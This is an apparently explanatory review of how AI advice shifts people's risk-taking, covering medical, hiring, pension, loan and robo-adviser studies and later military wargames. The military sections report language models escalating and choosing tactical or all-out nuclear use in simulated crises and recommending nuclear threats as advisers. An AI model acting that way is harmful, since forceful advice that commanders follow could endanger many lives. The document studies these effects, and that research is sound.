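| 6% | 50 | 47 | 27 |
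| 18% | 50 | 41 | 81 |

With a threshold of 10%, the doctor tests only the second group, for a total loss of 27 + 41 = 68. The recommendation lowers the threshold to 5%, so the doctor tests everyone and the loss rises to 88. The doctor is now more cautious about missing disease, but the patients are worse off because the examination no longer affects who gets tested.

If the aid shows the 12% prediction but withholds the recommendation, the cost returns to 68. But for a patient with a 60% risk, the doctor would probably order the test anyway, so the recommendation does little harm. Withholding it therefore helps most in borderline cases, where the person's own information is most likely to change the decision.

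People sometimes treat the prediction itself as a recommendation, as when a doctor reads a high score as an instruction to test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding the score can also help in such cases, even though this removes information. Withholding scores in a narrow range around the threshold for testing loses little, because testing and not testing have similar expected value there.

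If the aid must always recommend one of the two actions, their model generally implies that it should give the more distorting recommendation less often. A third option, such as "don't know", lets the designer do at least as well as the person or the algorithm alone, provided that the neutral message causes no extra loss and people interpret the aid correctly. The distortion could be useful if the person's original threshold was wrong, because it would pull decisions towards those the designer prefers.

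People may also dislike departing from advice whether or not doing so turns out to be a mistake. If every departure carries a penalty of 0.5 for the doctor, a recommendation to test lowers the threshold from 10% to (1 − 0.5)/10 = 5%. If the penalty is more than 1, the doctor will test even a patient who is certainly healthy. Kentucky's bail decisions fit either version, since Albright could show that recommendations changed decisions but could not show which penalty they changed.

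### Testing whether withholding helps

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested withholding recommendations in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant made 25 decisions and could earn a bonus for being right. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Whether the applicant was good depended on both the job and the personality type.

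The plain algorithm recommended what it would have chosen by itself. A complementary version ignored engineering applicants, who participants already knew were all good, and gave the best advice for the other jobs. The researchers also tested a variant of each version that withheld recommendations for two of the five personality types.

| Algorithm | Correct decisions, all recommendations shown | Correct decisions, some withheld |
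|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.2% | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 80.1% |

People without recommendations were right 69.5% of the time. Withholding some recommendations improved on the plain algorithm by more than chance would easily explain, but not on the complementary one. In theory, the complementary version with some recommendations withheld was the best of the four, and a perfectly rational participant using it would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants may have found it too complicated.

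The experiment supports designing recommendations around what people already know, but it does not directly test the extra cost in the model. Participants could see which personality types led to which message, so they could infer something about the applicant even when no message appeared. They also faced no audit. Better information could therefore explain the gain from withholding messages, even if the threshold did not change.

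### Naming only one harm

A typical risk score gives the probability of one harm, such as a loan default or a new crime, but leaves out the harm of rejecting a good borrower or jailing someone harmless. This could make people more cautious about the harm the score covers.

"20% will default" and "80% will repay" contain the same information, so a study could compare a screen that shows only the first with one that shows both. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports a similar experiment, in which participants who saw only death rates were less willing to choose surgery than those who saw survival rates or both. Green and Chen's loan result is consistent with this, since people who saw a default score rejected more applicants at equal perceived risk.

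But their bail score also covered only one harm, and it did not make participants more cautious overall. In the hiring experiment, people who saw only the probability of failure agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw both probabilities, although the agreement rate could have hidden a shift in caution. A score can also reassure a judge who is already worried about a new crime, and seeing that the risk is only 3% may make that judge more willing to release the defendant.

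The evidence therefore suggests that naming one harm can make people more cautious, particularly when they have little other information, but it does not suggest that risk scores generally have this effect. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a review of ways to explain risk to patients, cites advice to present positive and negative outcomes together. It also describes two patient aids that did this, but their effect on patients was not reported.

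Showing the harm done by a rejection or a jail term differs from rewording a prediction, because it adds information. *Owning Decisions* argues that even an aid that only describes a situation can favour some goals over others. A bail score gives a judge a number for the danger of release, but the judge has to estimate the damage from jail without one. If adding a number for that damage made judges more lenient, they might simply have learned that jail does more damage than they had thought.

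## The adviser's own attitude to risk, tested in finance

A risk score can cover a single harm, but a recommendation depends on how that harm is weighed against another. The recommendation therefore reflects an attitude to risk, whether or not its designer chose one deliberately. People who follow it may take risks that fit the adviser's attitude better than their own.

Investment is a good field for measuring this because researchers can calculate a portfolio's risk, usually as volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. A saver who accepts more volatility is bolder about losing money in a bad year, but may be more cautious about retiring with too little.

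### Two advisers with the same forecast

Suppose savers can choose between an account that pays a certain 2% a year and a share fund with an expected return of 6% and a volatility of 20%. Two advisers agree on these figures. Each rates a portfolio by a standard formula,

expected return − (g/2) × volatility²,

where g measures how much the adviser dislikes volatility. If a fraction s of the savings goes into shares, the expected return is 0.02 + 0.04s and the volatility is 0.2s. The rating is highest when s = 1/g. An adviser with a g of 1.25 therefore recommends 80% in shares, and an adviser with a g of 5 recommends 20%. Neither has made a mistake, and a saver who sees only the recommendation can't tell how much of it comes from the forecast and how much from the adviser's attitude.

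Pass-through is the fraction of the difference between two pieces of advice that carries over into recipients' final decisions. Suppose savers initially plan to hold an average of 45% in shares, and researchers show each saver one of two recommendations at random. The results might look like this.

| | Shares | Expected return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold advice | 80% | 5.2% | 16.0% |
| Cautious advice | 20% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
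| Savers after bold advice | 62% | 4.5% | 12.4% |
| Savers after cautious advice | 38% | 3.5% | 7.6% |

The recommendations differ by 60 percentage points and the savers' decisions by 24, so pass-through is 24/60 = 40%. In every row, the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the savings account divided by the volatility, is one-fifth. The advice therefore changed how much risk savers took but not the extra return per unit of risk.

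In this example, the savers with bold advice moved up by 17 points and the others moved down by 7. If the advice pulled each group 12 points toward the advice it received, both groups also became 5 points bolder for some other reason. They may have changed their minds on a second look, or felt safer because an AI was involved. Pass-through would be 40% with or without those 5 points, so it measures how much the advice's content influences people, but not whether having an adviser makes them bolder whatever the advice.

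### The Korean pension experiment

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured pass-through among 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, who bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, with a table showing each product's past returns, risk grade and volatility. They then saw a portfolio from an unnamed AI and could revise their own.

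Choi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of two portfolios. The aggressive one, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, had 60% in the five products graded high or very high risk, while the conservative one, from GPT-4o, had 20% in them. Both models had worked from the same table. On the researchers' assumptions, the aggressive portfolio had an expected return of about 6.0% a year before inflation and fees, with a volatility of 9.6%. The conservative portfolio's expected return was 2.9%, with a volatility of 3.3%.

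With eleven products, no single percentage describes a whole portfolio. Choi and colleagues therefore placed each portfolio p on a line between the conservative recommendation C and the aggressive recommendation A:

position = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|².

Each letter stands for a list of eleven percentages, one for each product, and the dot means multiplying the two lists' entries for each product and adding the results. The conservative portfolio scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1. A saver with everything in the guaranteed product scores −0.44, which is further from the aggressive portfolio than the conservative one is.

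Participants given the aggressive advice finished 0.37 higher on this line, after adjusting for where they started, so pass-through was 37% (95% interval 30% to 43%). Pass-through was similar for individual features of the portfolios.

| | Difference between recommendations | Difference between savers' final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 3.12 points | 1.22 points | 39% |
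| Volatility | 6.26 points | 2.15 points | 34% |
| Share in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Share in high- and very-high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |

About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation. On average, they moved about halfway to it, and many also made changes that the AI had not suggested. Pass-through was 41% among participants who saw a short rationale for the advice and 32% among those who did not, but chance could explain the gap.

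Overconfidence may have limited the AI's influence. When asked afterwards, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation. Only 3% were right. Those who were wrong moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much as the others, but in other directions. Since they answered after deciding, some may have been justifying a decision to ignore the advice.

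The two groups' final portfolios did not differ detectably in Sharpe ratio, but the researchers calculated these ratios as if the products' returns were uncorrelated, because the table gave no correlations. If every pair of products had a correlation of 0.2, the aggressive recommendation would have the better ratio instead of the worse one. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how much risk savers took than of whether that risk was worth taking.

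### Whether the savers' appetite changed

The recommendation added no facts about the products, since participants had the same table before and after seeing it. Their changes closely followed the percentages in the portfolio they received and were unrelated to those in the portfolio shown to the other group. As in the experiment with random lottery recommendations, people accepted different amounts of risk after different advice, but here the effect was far larger.

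Unlike those lottery players, the savers had some reason to believe that the adviser knew something they didn't, because past returns are an unreliable guide to the future. When an AI puts 30% of a pension into a product graded "very high risk", a saver may conclude that the product is safer or more profitable than it looks. Choi and colleagues asked participants whether their portfolio was riskier than the AI's, but a change in perceived risk could still explain part of the result. Many savers may instead have had no settled appetite for risk that the AI could change, and used the recommendation as a starting point for a decision they seldom make.

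The experiment also had no group without AI advice, so it can show that the advice savers get makes a difference, but not whether savers with an AI take more risk than savers without one. The stakes were low too, with a bonus of at most 30,000 won (roughly $20).

The experiment took place in spring 2024, and current models may recommend quite different portfolios. The 37% measures how people responded, so newer models don't by themselves make it outdated, but people who have since grown used to AI may follow its advice more or less closely.

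A more recent experiment, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), does include people who decided alone. Participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every case. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. But according to the University of Bayreuth (2026), the worse fund was simply more expensive, so choosing it was a mistake, not a decision to accept more risk for a higher expected gain.

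### Bankers, customers and personal loans

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested investment advice at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. An AI trained on about a million past loans predicted whether each borrower would default. It recommended investing in a loan if the expected payoff was higher than that of not investing.

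That rule sets a maximum default risk for each loan. If a loan earns 15 euros when the borrower repays and loses 60 when the borrower defaults, the AI recommends it up to a risk of 15/(15 + 60) = 20%. A customer who minds losing a euro twice as much as missing out on gaining one should stop at 15/(15 + 120) = 11%. At a 15% risk, the AI's recommendation to invest would be correct by its rule but wrong for that customer.

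In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, once alone and once after seeing the AI's risk category. Yang and colleagues withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the decision themselves. The bank supplied the categories, which were broad. "Low risk" meant a 20% to 40% chance of default, which, given the figures above, would be too high for any investor who wanted to make money on average.

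The bankers moved towards the AI's assessments but kept some of their own judgement. Their final risk ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 0.93 categories on a seven-category scale, and they agreed 70% of the time with its recommendations, which they had not seen. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

The bankers' pay also gave them a reason to recommend risky loans. They received ten euros for a correct recommendation, either to approve a loan that was repaid or to reject one that defaulted. Because both errors cost them the same, a banker who cared only about the money should have recommended any loan with a default risk below 50%. Customers lose more from a default than they gain from a repaid loan, so this payment rewarded advice that was too risky for them. The bankers may have considered their customers'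 interests anyway, but an organisation that scores its advisers on accuracy alone creates the same problem.

In the second stage, customers visiting two branches decided which of ten loans to invest in, using money from the researchers. They then received advice and decided again. Yang and colleagues told each customer, at random, that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups received the same advice, which bankers had produced using the AI.

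Customers followed advice from a banker working with an AI more often than advice from an AI alone, especially on riskier loans. Mentioning the AI made no clear difference when a banker was involved. In a follow-up online experiment, people did not seem to think the banker made the advice more accurate, but they trusted it more on an emotional level.

This hints that a human adviser can change decisions without changing perceived risk. A customer who feels reassured may accept a loan that still looks risky. But the main measure was agreement with the advice, which can rise without customers becoming more willing to take risks. The AI's own advice also differed from the bankers' version in the risk category of six loans and the recommendation on two. Yang and colleagues accounted for these differences in their analysis.

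Customers who relied more on the bankers' version earned more. With only ten loans, this is weak evidence about other investments. Both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten, and customers would gain less from following advice that was wrong more often.

### Robo-advice in savings plans

*On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) describes robo-advisers as programs that give investors cheap advice, typically based on characteristics such as their attitude to risk. Because savers tell such a program their attitude to risk before it advises them, a saver who buys shares on its advice may only be bringing their investments into line with an appetite for risk they already had.

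*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studies a robo-adviser for French employee savings plans. The robo-adviser proposes a portfolio and alerts savers when their holdings drift too far from the target, but savers can ignore both the proposal and the alerts. Savers who used the service paid more attention to their investments and traded more. An earlier version of the study reports that they also saved more and held more in shares.

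In an article by the investment research association Inquire Europe, Brière puts the increase in shares at "about 9%". Someone with 20% in shares would go to 29% if that means nine percentage points, but only to about 22% if it means 9% of the original holding.

Savers took more risk, and this shows in their returns. The trade article *Robo advice lifts member contributions* reports that users' annual returns rose by about 5.4 percentage points, or 80% of the 6.7% average. After adjustment for the extra risk of holding more shares, the gain was 3 to 4 points. Between a quarter and almost half of the increase therefore came from taking more risk, in a period when doing so raised returns.

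The alerts probably had a different effect from the original recommendation. Suppose a saver has 100 invested, with a target of 50% in shares. If share prices fall by 20%, shares make up 40 of the remaining 90, or 44%, and an alert prompts the saver to buy more. If share prices rise by 30% instead, shares make up 65 of 115, or 57%, and the alert prompts the saver to sell. Both trades return the saver to the same level of risk, although buying after a fall may look bold and selling after a rise may look cautious. Bianchi and Brière found that savers moved closer to the target after alerts, and Inquire Europe attributes two-thirds of the improvement in risk-adjusted returns to better rebalancing.

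Savers chose whether to use the service, and some may have signed up because they had already decided to buy more shares. Comparing their behaviour before and after they joined would not remove this problem. Brière also worked for the research arm of Amundi, the company that provided the service and the data, although this gives no specific reason to doubt the figures.

Even a reliable figure for the proportion of savings held in shares would not be enough to identify a change in risk appetite. Suppose a saver has half their money in one company's shares, which have a volatility of 40%, and the rest in cash. Their overall volatility is 20%. If a robo-adviser moves all of the savings into a broad share fund with a volatility of 20%, the proportion in shares doubles but the overall risk stays the same. Like a pilot who flies closer to a storm with a better weather display, the saver has used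 the added safety of diversification to hold more shares without accepting more risk.

This matters for services that also improve diversification. Choi and colleagues report that a 2024 study of robo-advice by Rossi and Utkus found better diversification and better risk-adjusted performance. Investors with the least diversified portfolios gained most. Research on such services therefore has to report both the proportion held in shares and the volatility of the whole portfolio, and ideally how risky investors believed the portfolio was.

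### Whether distrust protects investors

People who dislike taking advice from an AI might be less influenced by its attitude to risk. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) compared investors' stated preferences with what they did, in two experiments with 716 people. In each of 26 or 32 rounds, participants chose an investment, received advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final choice.

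The measure was the weight of advice,

(final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice).

In the first experiment, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.43. At that weight, someone who first invests 100 and is advised to invest 200 settles on 143. Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), yet they gave AI and human advice about the same weight. Only people with strong preferences followed their favoured kind of adviser more, so mild distrust of an adviser did little to reduce its influence.

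*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people in total. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. When other participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. People may have doubted the AI until they read its advice. The preference for ChatGPT's advice was weaker when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way.

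These results seem to conflict with those from the German bank, where customers relied less on an AI alone. Those customers were on a real visit to a branch and considering an unfamiliar, risky product, so a banker's reassurance may have mattered more to them. Greubel and colleagues also found that a chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

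Selective distrust could change the average amount of risk people take. Suppose investors give a weight of 0.5 to advice to invest less and 0.3 to advice to invest more. If an AI advises them to invest 100 less as often as 100 more, their investments fall by 50 half the time and rise by 30 the other half, an average fall of 10. They would become more cautious about losses even though the advice was balanced.

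Roberts found this kind of asymmetry in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, in which 384 people gave more weight to advice to invest less. Roberts had not predicted it, and the Korean experiment does not support it, since savers there moved about the same share of the way toward the aggressive portfolio as toward the conservative one. Professionals may be selective for other reasons. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that financial experts' acceptance of AI advice depended on what it recommended, and that they doubted that AI could use knowledge that is hard to put into words.

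### The risk attitudes of language models

If people adopt about a third of the difference between two recommendations, the amount of risk a model recommends will affect how much risk they take. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the language models tested recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution did little to reduce volatility over the long term, and could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested.

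That figure assumes that investors do exactly what the model recommends. If pass-through were 37%, as in Korea, and the loss shrank in proportion, the loss would be nearer £15,500. The professionals' fees also cancelled out much of their advantage. Human advisers have their own attitudes to risk, too. Choi and colleagues cite research by Foerster and others showing that financial advisers tailor portfolios to each client only to a limited extent.

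The models' caution might come from training that discourages harmful advice, but a comparison of portfolios can't establish the cause. The degree of caution also varies between models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o came from the same company and had the same information, yet one put three times as much as the other into high-risk products. A model that is careful with a pension may also take more risk in other kinds of decisions, since language models have tended to escalate in simulated military crises.

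A single model can also give inconsistent advice. Choi and colleagues sent each model the same prompt 100 times and used its most common portfolio in the experiment. That portfolio came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. A saver would probably ask once and receive one of the other answers, without knowing that the model might recommend a different level of risk if asked again.

A model's caution also depends on how the prompt is worded. In the framing study by Zhang and colleagues, models became more cautious when a question gave the chance of failure instead of the matching chance of success. An anxious saver who asks "how likely am I to lose money?" may therefore get more cautious advice than a confident one with the same finances. If both then move part of the way towards the advice they get, the difference between them will widen.

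## Military exercises and the argument from AI escalation

A language model that recommends a low-risk pension may still recommend force in a military crisis. Some analysts fear that such advice will make states more willing to start or widen a war. In an article for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach cites the aggressive behavior of language models in simulated nuclear wargames, and finds people's tendency to over-rely on decision aids even more troubling.

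The full argument runs as follows:

1. Language models escalate in simulated crises.
2. They also escalate when they only advise the person who decides.
3. Their advice reaches commanders.
4. Commanders move towards the advice they receive.
5. AI advice therefore makes states bolder in using force.

The argument also requires that the models recommend force more often than commanders would use it without advice. Suppose commanders deciding alone would use force in 30 of 100 crises, and that with advice they move halfway towards the AI's rate. An AI that recommends force in 40 of the crises would raise their figure to 35, while one that recommends it in 20 would lower their figure to 25.

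### Language models as national leaders

In a wargame, players act for the states or armed forces in an imagined crisis. Rivera and colleagues gave all the roles to language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early in the simulation more than chance would explain. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that the models acted without human oversight, so the experiment did not test them as advisers.

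In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had teams of experts play a two-move crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The published version, which covers 107 national security experts, concludes that the models' responses can be more aggressive than the experts'. How aggressive they were depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out the team's discussion or only state the team's actions.

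Those models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached a given level of violence.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
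|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates what GPT-5.2 chose. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Gemini chose its single all-out war deliberately. The list contained eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model picked any of them, and the models de-escalated only by reducing the violence.

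Some of this aggression probably came from the game's design. Payne described the leader of one of the two states as tolerant of risk. Twelve of the 21 games also had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with a deadline and in 17% of its games without one. A leader about to lose for good has less to lose by escalating, so a deadline can lead to more violence even when the leader's attitude to risk stays the same. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

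*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varied the rules of a simpler game more systematically, with four models and 80 games under each set of rules. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 81% when more states took part. It broke out in every game when the models were told that play would stop after ten rounds, but in only 42.5% when they could communicate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple changes to a model's instructions can also reduce escalation. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame with AI players for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and concluded that nobody yet knows the answer.

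Models therefore escalate in simulated crises, but how much depends heavily on the rules. Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether people in the same position would have been more restrained.

### Language models as advisers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models as advisers rather than as leaders trying to win. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict involving a nuclear-armed state. Eight models recommended an action for a named country. In the crisis scenarios, they could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The researchers put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order.

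The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of its answers. Gemini did so most often, but it also recommended no escalation most often (58%).

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap exists because a game offers many chances to use the weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a 2% chance in each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28% of them. The rest of the gap could come from the model's role, the pressure to win or the more desperate situations that develop during a long game. A model's record as a player is therefore a poor guide to the advice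 it will give.

Whether a nuclear threat is bold or cautious also depends on which harm is considered. A state that makes such a threat accepts a greater risk of nuclear war, usually to reduce its risk of losing a conventional war. The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate, since Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

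The advice was also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis question all agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24%, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, so a general who asked once could get either. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

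A fixed list of options may make models look more forceful than they would be in conversation. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions from all parts of the benchmark, the models proposed 40 alternatives. Many of these combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included a nuclear element.

Most importantly, Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to people, so their results can't show whether the models are more or less inclined to escalate than officials are. Even GLM would be a restraining influence if experienced officials would recommend a nuclear threat in 30% of these crises, and even ERNIE would be a dangerous one if the officials' figure were 2%. The expert comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is more useful here, but it covers one crisis and models from 2024 or earlier.

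### What reaches commanders

A language model's advice can matter even when the model isn't connected to a weapon. Payne told Axios that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The same article reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid to seize Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president.

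Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that 20 people in an American army corps, using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders, within minutes, information that used to take hours or days.

These examples show that AI output reaches commanders, but most of it concerns where a target is or which target to strike first. Officers usually need a list of targets only after their state has decided to fight. There is far less public evidence that a model has recommended whether to start a war, issue a nuclear threat or back down, which are the choices the simulations test. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of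 decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises do not cover the analysis leaders read before they decide.

### Whether officers follow the advice

Several writers assume that commanders will defer to AI. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for instance, argues that time pressure and high stakes strengthen automation bias in command posts, and supports this with general psychological research. Kahn and colleagues tested the assumption on future officers.

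In May 2025 they recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians came from nine countries, had all attended university and were no older than 25. Each participant practised on five pictures of aircraft and then classified ten more as friendly or enemy, using the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

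After most pictures, participants received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The message described the adviser as extensively tested or as "still undergoing testing". The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time however the adviser was described.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
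| Changed it after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed it after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed it when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with an AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

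The cadets changed their answers less than the civilians did and followed wrong AI advice less than half as often. They also paid attention to the adviser's testing, while the civilians hardly reacted to it. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no clear difference to either group. If officers deferred to anything that came from a computer, one would expect the opposite.

The article's summary tables give higher rates of changed answers, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. The lower figures may come from dividing the changes after one kind of advice by all the rounds with advice, because the civilians' rates after AI advice (12.1%) and human advice (11.1%) add up to about 23%. On either set of figures, cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than civilians.

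Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it, but they acknowledge that the comparison with civilians can't establish this. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common, and were better at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets classified 77% of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%. The civilians did hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. A large gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

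The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably far too high. The number of rounds in the analysis matches the total number of easier rounds with an AI, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting its advice.

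### "Friend" and "enemy"

These results do not show whether the cadets became bolder, because Kahn and colleagues do not report them separately for "friend" and "enemy" advice. An officer who wrongly accepts "enemy" could shoot down a friendly aircraft, while one who wrongly accepts "friend" could let an attacker through.

Suppose two groups each receive 100 wrong "enemy" messages and 100 wrong "friend" messages. One group follows eight of each kind, and the other follows 16 of the "enemy" messages and none of the "friend" messages. Their published rates would be identical, because each group followed 8% of the wrong advice. But the second group made twice as many errors that endanger friendly crews and none that endanger its own base. Only that pattern would suggest that advice makes people more willing to risk killing their own side.

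The experiment therefore measures deference. It would be a limited test of risk appetite even with the missing split, because participants labelled aircraft but did not decide whether to fire, and they did not report how sure they were.

The same is true of the larger survey from which the civilians came. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most, which suggests that trust in AI is highest among people with some knowledge of it. People who did badly during practice also changed their answers more often, which again could be a sensible response to their lack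 of skill.

### Decisions to shoot

An Australian experiment did ask participants whether to fire. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets twelve video clips each. In the scenario, the cadets controlled a remote weapon that protected a patrol, and had orders to open fire only on "positive identification of hostile intent". In each clip, a stranger approached with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some clips had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and these labels were sometimes wrong.

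The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. That explanation would apply less to a commander who reads an AI's summary of a distant crisis and cannot see it directly.

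This result doesn't rule out a change in risk appetite, because the analysis combines correct decisions to shoot with correct decisions to hold fire. If labels made the cadets more willing to shoot both armed and unarmed strangers, the gains and losses in accuracy could cancel out, as in the hiring study on framing. Separate figures for the two kinds of clip would show such a shift.

What the stranger was holding affected the cadets' decisions much more than the labels did. If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their estimates for the sharper version of one series of clips imply that cadets correctly shot about 93% of people with a rifle but correctly spared only about 29% of those with a camera. Whether or not they saw a label, the cadets were evidently very cautious about losing a member of the patrol and accepted a high risk of killing someone harmless.

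### What senior officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed student officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Unlike cadets, some of these officers will advise presidents. They read short descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a comparable enemy. The descriptions varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. After each description, officers rated their trust in the technology, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

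Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. A technology in the deadliest category lowered trust by 0.31 compared with one that killed at most two civilians, a drop of more than one step on the original five-point scale. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more with international regulation than without it.

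These answers conflict with the view that officers accept whatever a machine recommends. They also show officers weighing one harm against another when deciding how much risk to accept. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

But the survey measured attitudes, and people who say they distrust a system may still follow it under pressure. The descriptions also stated how many people the technology had killed. A commander considering an AI's recommendation has to estimate that number, and might underestimate it because the AI seems competent. Although Lushenko describes the study as being about strategic decisions, officers rated a technology in an ongoing war and never received advice on whether to start or escalate a war.

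### From following advice to using force

No experiment has tested the whole argument by giving some commanders a model's advice in a crisis, giving others different advice or none, and comparing how much force they use. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect on human decisions to future research. There is good evidence that models can give forceful advice, but the evidence that officers would adopt it is mixed and comes from tasks that have little in common with choosing between war and peace.

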